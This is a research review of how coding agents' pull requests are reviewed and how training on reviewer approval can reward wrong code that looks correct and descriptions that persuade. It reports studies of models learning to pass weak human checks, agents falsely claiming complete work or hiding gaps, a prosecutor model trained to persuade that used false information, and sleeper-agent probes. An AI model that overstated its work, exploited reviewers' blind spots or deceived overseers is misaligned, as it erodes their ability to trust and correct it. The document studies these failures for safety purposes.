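A diff can also hide that an agent has reimplemented a function the project already has. The code works and the tests pass, but someone who later fixes a bug in the original may not know about the copy. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for functions that behave similarly. For every pull request, they compared each new function with all the existing ones and recorded the closest match.

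The average score was 0.287 for the agents' pull requests and 0.153 for the human ones. The score measures similarity rather than the number of duplicates, so the difference doesn't show that agents duplicated code nearly twice as often. Huang and colleagues tried to exclude functions that someone had merely moved or renamed, and checked ten examples by hand.

Huang and colleagues then studied how reviewers reacted to 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects. They used a language model to label the reviewers' comments with one of six emotions or "neutral", which was the most common label for both agents' and humans' work. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on humans' work more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues conclude that the agents' code looks plausible on the surface, which masks its redundancy. They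 suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible, since it rewards models for appearing helpful. But they cannot test that suggestion with their data, because they compared agents with people, not a model before and after RLHF.

The comments are weak evidence that reviewers missed anything, because a reviewer can reject a change politely or complain about one and still merge it. The duplication scores came from a single project and the comments from many, so the pull requests with duplicated code may not be the ones that received mild comments. Reviewers may also have been mild because they saw little point in getting angry at a program.

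Many comments on agents' work are instructions, too. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied review comments from AIDev, the public dataset of pull requests that Huang and colleagues also used. In projects with pull requests from both humans and agents, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests told an agent what to do, compared with under 2% of those on humans' pull requests. A comment such as "@copilot fix the formatting" sounds neutral whatever its writer thinks of the code. Huang and colleagues also warn that their emotion model was trained on general English and may misread technical discussion. A better test would count how often reviewers point out known duplicates in pull requests.

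*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, an opinion piece, also supports the idea that polished code makes reviewers less careful. It argues that language models produce plausible-looking code even when it is faulty, and that people tend to check less when they trust an automated system. A human author's confusion often shows in clumsy names or a half-finished comment, which hint at where to look, but an agent's mistakes may come without such signs.

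Practitioners have written a lot about how AI affects reviewers' attention, and some warn of "cognitive surrender", in which developers stop building the understanding that review once required. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads and had language models label the themes in a sample of 3,100. They used these themes to build, largely by hand, a theory with 67 relationships between factors such as review load, thoroughness and code quality. Its central claim is that the team's expertise and how it organizes review, rather than AI itself, determine whether review gets better or worse.

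Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as something for others to test. Their sources are opinions, some of which may be AI-written, and vendors and enthusiastic early adopters are probably overrepresented. Reviewers also have trouble noticing when they become less vigilant, because they rarely learn which bugs they missed. An experiment like Singh and colleagues' could test the theory directly if it kept the bug the same, varied the names, comments and layout, and counted approvals.

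### Whether reviewers distrust agents' code

Reviewers say they are harder on agents' changes than on human ones. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Each answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes. Nearly two thirds (64.9%) reported lower initial trust in the AI-written ones, 24.3% reported the same trust and 10.9% reported more.

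| Share of respondents | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block the change over an unresolved doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve it and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

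The last two rows come from a question about part of a change that is probably correct but that the reviewer can't verify in the time available. Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing project context and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but is wrong. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a companion paper apparently based on the same survey, reports that respondents did not treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change outright. They wanted a limited scope, an explanation tied to the project and a person who would take responsibility for the code.

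If reviewers behave as they say, this is good news for training on approval, because a reviewer who works through the critical cases is harder to fool than one who sees passing tests and merges. There is some evidence that reviewers do behave this way. The companion paper cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which humans went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, although the extra rounds could also mean that the code needed more repairs. Rahman and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which 28 students inspected and repaired generated code. Telling them that a language model had written it increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance.

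Other behavioural evidence is less encouraging. In Singh and colleagues' much larger experiment, the AI label had no detectable effect on decisions. Researchers at Saarland University (2025) found that programmers working with an AI assistant were more likely than those paired with another human to accept suggestions without examining them critically, assuming the code would work. However, writing code with an assistant differs from reviewing, because a reviewer's task is to look for problems, while a programmer in the middle of a task mostly wants to get on with it.

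There are several reasons to expect reviewers to be less cautious in practice than they say they are. Blocking a real change delays the project and makes more work for everyone, whereas a questionnaire answer has no such consequences. Questions that place human and AI authors side by side may encourage people to report a contrast, although respondents could answer that there was none. People with strong opinions about AI may also have been more willing to take part. Rahman and colleagues treat the answers as reported judgements, not as evidence of how authorship changes behaviour. Respondents reported using no more kinds of checks on AI-written code than on human code, with an average of 2.90 against 3.03. They did report a shift towards running or inspecting tests, which 65.0% selected for AI-written code and 52.1% for human code.

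A more basic limitation is that caution doesn't help reviewers catch a well-hidden bug, because such a bug gives them no reason to doubt the code. The survey question only concerns doubts that reviewers already have. General wariness could even favor well-hidden bugs during training.

Suppose half of an agent's changes are correct, and reviewers approve 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, for an average approval rate of 60%. If they approve changes with a certain hidden bug 55% of the time, training discourages that bug because its approval rate is below average. Now suppose reviewers become warier and approve only 75% of correct changes and 20% of wrong ones, which lowers the average to 47.5%. If they still approve the hidden bug 55% of the time because nothing about it looks suspicious, training reinforces it, at least until the agent improves enough to push the average above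 55%.

Wariness helps when it leads reviewers to investigate, for example by running the code on unusual inputs. A reviewer who tests the string function with a flag emoji will catch a bug that general suspicion alone would not reveal.

### Changes that nobody visibly reviewed

All of this assumes that a person examined the change, but often there is no sign that anyone did. Duma and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Only 15.9% showed human participation in the review. About 23% had review comments from AI agents alone, and 61.4% had no recorded review.

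These figures understate human oversight because some maintainers read a diff carefully and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues could not identify these cases and counted them as unreviewed. But they also counted any human comment as participation, including "thanks" or an instruction to an agent, so some of the 15.9% involved no real evaluation of the code.

In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones, so low participation isn't specific to agents' work. This is hard to reconcile with the extra caution reported in the survey, unless reviewers exercise that caution silently or mostly in other projects. However, among the pull requests that received a review, humans were the only commenters on 25.2% of the human-written ones but 8.1% of the agents'.

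Human review of agents' changes has probably become more common since then. Agarwal and colleagues followed merged pull requests over time in a different set of projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the human baseline of about 14%. Their sample contains only merged changes, while Duma and colleagues' contains all pull requests, so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

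Agarwal and colleagues cite another study in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' changes and commented less over time. That finding is compatible with more frequent review, since people could be reviewing more changes but each one less thoroughly.

The reviewer may also be the person who asked for the change. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who started the agent was the only one to examine 40.1% of its pull requests, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. This developer knows best what the agent was supposed to do, but also wants the task finished. Agents' changes receive either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on whether this developer counts as an independent reviewer.

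A company that uses merges as a reward would therefore mix considered judgements with decisions made after little or no inspection. Suppose reviewers who read a change approve 90% of correct code and 30% of wrong code, but maintainers merge half of all changes unread. Projects then merge 95% of the correct changes and 65% of the wrong ones. A rise of one percentage point in the share of correct changes raises the merge rate by 0.3 points, compared with 0.6 if reviewers had read every change.

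Maintainers are probably more likely to approve a change without careful review if it is short, has passed its automated checks and appears to affect nothing important. An agent can influence all of these, for example by splitting a risky change into several harmless-looking ones. A reward for merged changes would therefore favour whichever habits attract the least attention, whereas skipping reviews at random would mainly slow learning, much as random errors in a test suite do.

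When only AI agents reviewed a change before it was merged, the reward partly reflects a model's judgement. The same model can review thousands of changes in much the same way, so any blind spot it has will recur far more consistently than a tired maintainer's lapses, and an agent in training would have many more chances to find it.

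## Code that looks correct to human evaluators

Patterns in reviewers' errors matter for training only if a model learns to exploit them. Wen and colleagues came closest to testing this with code. They trained a model on an automatic stand-in for human checking, then paid people to judge programs it wrote before and after training. People accepted more of the wrong programs written after training than of those written before. Other researchers have since found serious flaws in the setup, mainly in a companion experiment on answering questions about stories.

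### A reward modelled on how people check programs

The experiment used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic programming problems. Each problem has a written description, a reference solution and an average of 34 tests, designed by people who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

The researchers started with Deepseek-Coder-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it to imitate reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then applied reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update to the model small. They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning.

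Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people check code. Participants wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept the inputs simple, avoiding large numbers and complicated strings. The researchers based the reward on this habit. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't, and a test counted as simple if many of the starting model's attempts passed it.

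For the JavaScript string function, the two simplest tests might use an ordinary word and an empty string. A function that splits flag emoji would pass both and receive the same reward as a correct one.

Wen and colleagues later measured how well this reward, which was based on two easy tests, correlated with their evaluators' verdicts. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement, the correlation was 0.59. That was close to the 0.63 between one human's verdicts and another's, and higher than the 0.49 between actual correctness and human verdicts.

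This makes the reward a reasonable model of these particular evaluators. But the programming model's training used no human feedback. The reward depended only on a program's output, so clearer names or more confident comments could not have raised it, though they might well have swayed a person.

### Ten students with ten minutes each

Wen and colleagues hired 20 evaluators, gave each ten practice programs, and kept the ten who worked carefully and didn't cheat. Most were students of computer science or electronic engineering, all had experience with Python, and some had taken part in programming contests.

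Evaluators had ten minutes per program. They could read the problem and the code, write their own test cases and run the program on them. The interface blocked copying to prevent them from pasting the code into ChatGPT. Evaluators then rated their confidence that the program was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A fully confident verdict paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong.

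The study covered 250 problems, with one program from each model per problem. Evaluators did not know which model had written a program, and nobody judged the same problem twice. The models had both succeeded or both failed on 200 of the problems, in balanced numbers, and only one had succeeded on the other 50. Wen and colleagues reweighted the verdicts to estimate the overall rates. For the false approval rate, they used only problems that both models got wrong, so a change in the mix of problems could not distort the comparison.

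### More approval without more correct programs

After reinforcement learning, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, while correctness barely improved.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, as a share of all verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The approval rate rose by 14.3 points and evaluators' error rate by 14.4. Approving a wrong program raises both rates, while approving a correct one raises approval and lowers error, so nearly all of the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

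The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending 18 seconds longer on them and writing slightly more tests with more varied inputs. But they were already close to the ten-minute limit, so they had little room to increase their effort.

Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs. A paired t-test on their error rates gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. This means that a difference at least this large would occur about 5% of the time if training had no average effect on evaluators' errors. A cruder calculation, which counts only the direction of each change, gives a probability of about 0.02 that nine or more of ten people would change in the same direction by luck. Training therefore probably had some real effect on these evaluators.

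The size of the increase is much less certain. The false approval rates are based on roughly 100 problems. If each program received one verdict, a 95% confidence interval for the 18-point increase runs from about 5 to 32 points. Neither this interval nor the p-values account for differences between training runs, and a second run with the same reward might have produced a model that behaved somewhat differently.

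Wen and colleagues also trained a comparison model that was rewarded only for passing all of a problem's tests. Evaluators judged its programs on 160 of the 250 problems. Training made its programs correct more often, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. Evaluators' confidence also better matched whether the programs were correct. The weak two-test reward probably accounts for most of the effect, because reinforcement learning on these problems did not make wrong programs much harder to catch when the reward required passing every test.

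### How wrong programs got through

The starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, even though training had not included those tests.

In one example, both models wrote a wrong program for the same problem. The starting model put part of the logic in a separate function called `check`, where evaluators easily found the mistake. The trained model used complicated nested loops and conditions, with no helper functions. Evaluators focused on writing tests instead of following the logic, and the program passed every test they wrote. It passed only 26.8% of the full APPS test suite, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program, which they had rejected.

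The paper gives the same figure, 26.8%, for another program, which passed four of an evaluator's tests. The evaluator was fully confident in it. In that example, the starting model's program passed none of the full suite. The repeated figure may be a coincidence or a mistake in one of the captions. The pattern holds either way, because in another example the trained model's program passed 32.6% of the full suite and all three of the evaluators' tests, while evaluators rejected a clearer program that passed 58.1% of the full suite.

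Wrong programs from the trained model generally had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code). They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In one problem, a cinema clerk starts with no money and sells 25-ruble tickets to a queue of people holding notes of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The program has to determine whether the clerk can give everyone change.

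The starting model's solution read the notes of the previous two customers without checking that there were two. Evaluators spotted this quickly, since reading outside a list is a common bug. The trained model's solution included that check. It was still wrong, but it passed all five tests that evaluators tried.

Wen and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how many false approvals each habit caused. A model could also develop these habits without anticipating what people will do, because a model that gets better at passing two easy tests will also tend to pass other easy tests, and the evaluators mostly wrote easy tests.

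Another result fits this simpler explanation. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the trained model's wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Probes work very well on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers have deliberately trained to write flawed code when it sees a trigger. On the programs from this experiment, the probe did little better than guessing. The model may not have internally represented its programs as faulty, which would leave the probe with nothing to detect. The probe may also have measured the wrong signal.

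### Opaque code and polished code

Wrong code can look correct in two ways. It can be so opaque that the reviewer gives up on understanding it and relies on a few tests. It can also be polished, with a tidy, conventional style that leads the reviewer to trust it and check less. Opaque code should take reviewers more effort than polished code.

Wen and colleagues' results support the first explanation. The programs became more tangled, and evaluators spent slightly more time and wrote more tests. If polished code had made them less careful, they would probably have spent less time.

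The reward could not have favoured opaque code directly, because readability does not affect whether a program passes two tests. The tangled code must have been a side effect. For example, a model might learn to handle easy inputs one by one, which produces many branches and little structure. Human approval could reward opaque code directly, since Singh and colleagues found that reviewers accept more wrong revisions when code is complex. But a maintainer can also reject a change simply because it is hard to read.

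Practitioners worry more about polish. Agarwal and colleagues propose, in a still untested theory, that reviewers read clean, idiomatic-looking code less deeply and so review it less effectively, though scepticism towards AI-written code can compensate. They also use the term "opacity", but in a different sense, to mean that nobody can explain why an agent's code is the way it is because no human author formed the intention behind it. A pull request can be opaque in this sense even if every line is easy to read, so a reviewer may face both problems at once.

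Developers' choices suggest that human approval rewards clarity. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared developers' choices between two pieces of code with those of 13 models acting as judges, using about 500 developer choices in each of three settings. When developers picked a completion to insert into a file, they gave more weight than the models to whether the code was clear and explicit, and less to whether it did what the context called for. They also cared more about clarity than the models did when they gave instructions for an edit.

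The model judges were poor substitutes for people. Even the best agreed with developers only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance, so training a coding agent on a model's judgements might put different pressure on it than training it on developers' own choices. Developers' choices would push the agent towards clear-looking code, which the two-test reward did not do at all. Mittal and colleagues did not measure whether the preferred code was correct, so they cannot say whether developers were giving up correctness for clarity.

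Correctness still matters to human evaluators. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 models and found that functional correctness combined with following instructions on things like style predicted human preference substantially better than either did alone. A model whose code only looked tidy would lose some of that preference, provided people could tell that the code didn't work.

Human evaluators often can't tell whether code is correct by reading it. *BigCodeArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models' code, describes two photo gallery websites written by different models. Both programs looked reasonable as text, and the difference became obvious only when people ran them. Running code helps most when any ordinary use exposes the fault, as with a broken web page. Wen and colleagues' evaluators could also run the programs, but they accepted nearly half of the wrong ones because the faults appeared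 only on inputs they did not try.

People can approve wrong code even when it is short and simple. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions, short statements of what must be true at some point in a program. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, so they approved about half of the incorrect assertions. They were about equally confident either way. The study involved no training on approval, but it suggests that an agent that supplies its own checks along with its code could often get incorrect checks approved.

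There is some evidence that training a model for the appearance of its code can make the code worse. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes MPCoder, which teaches a model to write Java in each user's style. The model's style score rose from 46.3 to 66.2, while its share of correct solutions on a separate set of problems fell from 30.5% to 26.2%. In another study covered by the review, a model rewarded only for code quality produced empty programs or nothing but comments, which no reviewer would approve.

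The review found no well-documented study that used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on readability and then measured the results independently, so there is no equivalent of Wen and colleagues' experiment for polished code. Polished code may well be the greater risk in real review, where approval depends partly on how code reads, but the evidence that training can produce it is separate from the evidence that it misleads people.

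### Missing information in the training setup

Wen and colleagues' paper stood out because they said they had studied misleading behaviour "under a standard RLHF pipeline". Earlier demonstrations had used prompts, data or rewards designed to produce bad behaviour. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on the experiment, but found problems when they examined its code. They published their critique in ICLR Blogposts and presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026.

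Most of Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's work concerns the question-answering half of the paper, in which a model reads a story, chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to determine the answer, and it rated 86% to 88% of them insufficient. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story.

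Under these conditions the model usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognized it, so a convincing argument was the main thing left to reward. The model's answers show that it had little basis for choosing one. Before reinforcement learning it chose answer B 88.5% of the time, and afterwards it gave the same letter in about 98% of cases.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll first reproduced the original pattern, in which the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and revised the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy improved greatly as the reward rose.

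A further run makes this harder to interpret. It used the newer model and the revised prompts but left the missing information out again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This contradicts the critique's claim that the missing information entirely explains the original result. The omission explains why the model could not learn to be right, but something about the older model or the prompts must also have contributed to the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll point out that a finding that disappears after either kind of change is fragile, whichever one is responsible.

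The programming half had a milder version of the same problem. The code limited problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which truncated about 30% of them (the critique's summary says 35%). A model given a truncated description may miss a condition or the sample inputs. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which was too short for many reference solutions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll suggest that the output limit could have encouraged dense code, and that missing instructions could have encouraged extra branches to cover possible requirements. Either would make programs harder for people to read.

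They did not rerun the programming experiment or repeat the human study for either task. They checked the lengths of the prompts and solutions, and confirmed that the starting model solved about 35% of the problems, close to the paper's figure. They wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of the programming result.

### How much of the result survives

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used a flawed reward to simulate imperfect supervision. They said they had never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive anyone, and argued that an exploitable reward does not make the resulting behaviour intentional. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do this. They said they had hidden the story from the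 reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

This is not very convincing for question answering. The human evaluators had three minutes, but they had the story, and someone who can skim a text or look up a quotation is in a much better position than a judge who has never seen it. The paper did not mention these limits, so readers could reasonably take "standard" to mean that the model had the information it needed. The question-answering half of the paper is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

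The reply is stronger for programming. The paper openly describes the two-test reward and bases it on what people did in the pilot study, and real reviewers do run short of time to write tests. The dispute over whether the effect was "unintended" is partly about wording, since Wen and colleagues deliberately chose a weak reward but did not choose how the model would respond to it.

The comparison model also supports the paper's case. If it trained under the same length limits, as seems likely, some of its problem descriptions were also cut off, and it was under the same pressure to write short programs. Yet it became more correct, and evaluators caught its mistakes much more easily. In that case, the limits alone would not explain the rise in false approvals, although they could have made it larger. Perhaps the model falls back on easy cases mainly when the problem description is cut off.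 Recalculating the false approval rates using only the problems whose descriptions fit would partly test this, without any new training.

The programming experiment therefore remains decent evidence for the fairly narrow claim that rewarding a small model for passing the kind of simple tests people write can make its wrong programs more likely to pass human checking, without making its programs correct more often. The 18-point increase isn't a reliable estimate for other systems, because the experiment had only one trained model, ten evaluators and a flawed setup.

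### From a contest problem to a pull request

Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged standalone APPS programs against a precise description of what each program should do. A maintainer reviewing a pull request often has a vague issue report and has to consider what else in the project the change might break. The evaluators also had no written explanation from the model and could not discuss the code or request changes.

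The experiment could overstate or understate the problem in real review. Maintainers usually know their project far better than a student knows a new contest problem, and automated tests catch many simple mistakes before a maintainer sees the code. But maintainers may spend less than ten minutes on each change, and they aren't paid $9 for a correct verdict as the students were. The students were also looking specifically for errors, while a maintainer has to consider design, style and priorities too.

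A bigger difference is that the model wrote each program in a single attempt and could not run it, while a coding agent can test its own work and fix what fails. Today's agents also solve a far larger share of such problems, so they have less to gain from false approvals. An 18-point rise in the false approval rate adds about 12 points to overall approval when 35% of programs are correct, but less than 1 point when 95% are. Any similar effect on a current agent would have to come from tasks it still often gets wrong.

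### Experiments on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the programming experiment on a newer model, but several groups have studied parts of it, usually without human evaluators.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewarding models for the share of tests passed can reinforce shortcuts, such as fitting a program to the supplied tests, and penalize programs that need only a small repair. In preliminary runs for *COBALT* (2026), a method for training models to improve code over several attempts, such a reward taught models to keep producing partly correct programs. The developers switched to a reward of 1 for passing every test and at most 0.2 for anything less, before small adjustments for progress and format. Both results are consistent with the view of Wen and colleagues that a model will stop at partial solutions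 if they earn enough reward.

In Zhang's experiment with leaky test suites, by contrast, training did not make false passes more common. The choice of tests may explain the difference. Zhang used each task's ordinary tests, whereas Wen and colleagues picked the two that the starting model found easiest. Once the model passes both, it has little left to learn from. Zhang's models were also smaller and the tasks shorter, so the two results don't conflict directly.

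Current models still have trouble recognizing wrong code that looks right. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of plausible patches. At every setting, the models wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected. Part of this imbalance may be due to unusually strict tests, which count a patch as wrong if it fails in rare cases. With more reasoning effort, the models identified the actual defect in a larger share of the 55 wrong patches. The study tested AI reviewers, not humans, and did not train an agent against them, but a company that used their verdicts as a reward would start with a high false approval rate.

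The later study closest in spirit, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), does not involve code. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to act as a prosecutor and persuade a juror to convict in games built from historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Over 100 training steps, the model used false information and misrepresentation much more, based on another model's check of the transcripts.

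This reward depended only on persuasion, so it resembles the question-answering setup in which being right did not help. A coding agent, by contrast, can usually earn approval by fixing the bug. But the prosecutor's use of such tactics increased most when the juror was harder to persuade, so tougher reviewers alone may not keep an agent honest when it can't find the fix.

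## Persuasive pull-request descriptions

Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged programs that came without explanations. A maintainer usually gets a description with the diff, and an agent that learns from approval can change how it writes both descriptions and code. Good descriptions help reviewers, so a definition of persuasion has to distinguish helping reviewers from winning undeserved approval.

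### What counts as persuasion

A pull-request description is persuasive if it raises the chance of approval beyond what the change merits. A change merits the decision the same reviewer would make after learning how the code behaves. Suppose 30% of reviewers would approve a faulty version of the JavaScript string function from the diff alone, and 45% would approve it if they also read the agent's description. If none of them would approve it knowing that it splits flag emoji, the description has added 15 percentage points of undeserved approval.

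A change can merit approval without being perfect. If the description admits that flag emoji still break, a maintainer may merge the function anyway because it improves on what the project had. The definition also requires only an effect on reviewers, not a false statement or an intention to mislead. If training increases that effect, the result is a form of deceptive inflation.

Suppose a clear, accurate description of a correct function cuts the review from twenty minutes to five and raises approval from 80% to 90%. This isn't persuasion, because fully informed reviewers would approve the function anyway. But suppose the agent writes just as clearly about a function with a fault that the agent hasn't noticed. The summary leads a few reviewers to skim the diff, and approval rises from 30% to 33%. That three-point increase is persuasion, even though the agent was honest. Judging a style of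 description therefore requires knowing its effect on the approval of both correct changes (t) and wrong ones (f).

Field studies rarely record whether the code was correct, so they can't separate the two effects. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analyzed 80,000 pull requests from before coding agents existed. The odds of a merge were 12–20% higher when the description explained the code, and 64–72% higher when the author asked for a particular kind of feedback. Pull requests with such requests also had longer reviews and more comments, so the requests don't seem to have made reviewers careless. Explaining how the change was tested had no detectable association with merging.

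*Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024) studied 18,256 pull requests in which an early GitHub tool had written part of the description. Compared with other pull requests in the same projects, and after adjusting for measured differences, reviews were an estimated 19.3 hours shorter and the odds of a merge were 1.57 times as high. Clearer explanations could produce this result, but so could reviewers' misplaced trust, or developers using the tool on changes that were easier to accept in ways the adjustment missed.

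### False claims, omissions and misleading truths

A description can win undeserved approval in three ways. The agent could falsely claim that the string function handles flag emoji. It could omit that flags failed in a private check. Or it could write "all tests pass" when no test contains a flag, which is true but misleading.

Agents often make false claims when they tell developers about their work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. The reports went to the person directing the agent, who can question it immediately, but they serve much the same purpose as a pull-request description.

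Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often alongside real edits and passing checks. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request hadn't changed. The sample includes only errors that users noticed, so errors that are hard to spot are probably underrepresented.

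Omissions are harder to find because there is no sentence to check. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in at once, then used the logs to see which files each agent had opened. One distinctive line was enough for a file to count. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

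Among these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8%, failed to mention the gap in 27.5% and disclosed it in the rest. The mix varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete reviews and never simply left the gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in only 10% but failed to mention the gap in 66%. A company that checked only for false statements would rate Grok-4.6 the most honest of the twelve, although about three quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading.

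Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted incomplete coverage missed even more, 77%, but they had warned their readers. These rates may not apply to pull requests, because the tasks were deliberately demanding and the agents were reviewing files rather than submitting code.

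**True statements that mislead** are the hardest type to detect, because checking each sentence for accuracy would not expose them. A test can catch a fault only if it runs the faulty code and then checks the result. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, ran the test suites for 1,664 merged Python pull requests by agents. In 64.8% of them, the project's existing tests ran none of the lines the agent had changed. "All existing tests pass" would be true of such a change but would give almost no evidence of whether it works. In Java projects, existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines, compared with 27.0% in Python.

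Agents changed tests in 605 Python pull requests, but the changed tests ran more of the new code in only 22.5% of them. In most of the others, the agent had added tests that ran other code. Error-handling code had the least coverage, and a reviewer is unlikely to trigger it by trying the program on ordinary inputs. Dipongkor and colleagues did not read the descriptions, so it is unclear how many of these agents presented passing tests as evidence.

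A test can also run a line of code without checking what it does. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files by agents and concluded that the number of test files greatly overstates how much they verify. But pull requests whose tests contained strong checks had 1.28 times the odds of being merged, after adjusting for the agent, the size of the change and other factors. Maintainers may therefore give some credit for real verification, although projects with strict testing standards could also attract better changes.

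*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* gives some idea of how an incomplete explanation affects people who can see all the code. The researchers kept each function and assertion the same and varied the comment explaining the assertion. Some comments were exact, while others left out one of its conditions. Participants judged the assertion less accurately with an incomplete comment than with an exact one. They were also more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5).

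Participants were not significantly more accurate with exact comments than with no comments, so good explanations may help less than people expect. Accuracy was 54.3% with incomplete comments and 62.7% with none, but that difference could easily be chance. These figures count both accepting wrong assertions and rejecting correct ones as mistakes, so they are not false approval rates.

### Crude mismatches and how reviewers treat them

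Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that don't match their diffs. They gave each of 23,247 pull requests by five agents a score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3·s_s + 0.4·s_f + 0.3·s_t

The first part, s_s, measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. The second, s_f, measures whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests or documentation, were changed. The third, s_t, measures whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues counted a total score below 0.61 as a strong mismatch. If a description mentions new tests but the diff contains none, s_f is 0 and the total cannot exceed 0.6, however high the other two parts are.

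None of the three parts depends on what the code does. A description that falsely claims support for flag emoji could score a perfect 1 if it is a suitable length, mentions the right files and sounds like a description of a new feature.

To validate the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 descriptions by hand. Of the 31 descriptions the score flagged, 23 were clearly misaligned (a precision of 0.74). It missed 19 of the 42 clearly misaligned descriptions (a recall of 0.55). Flagged descriptions were about three times as common in the labelled sample as in the full dataset, so the score may miss a larger fraction of the mismatches in the full dataset.

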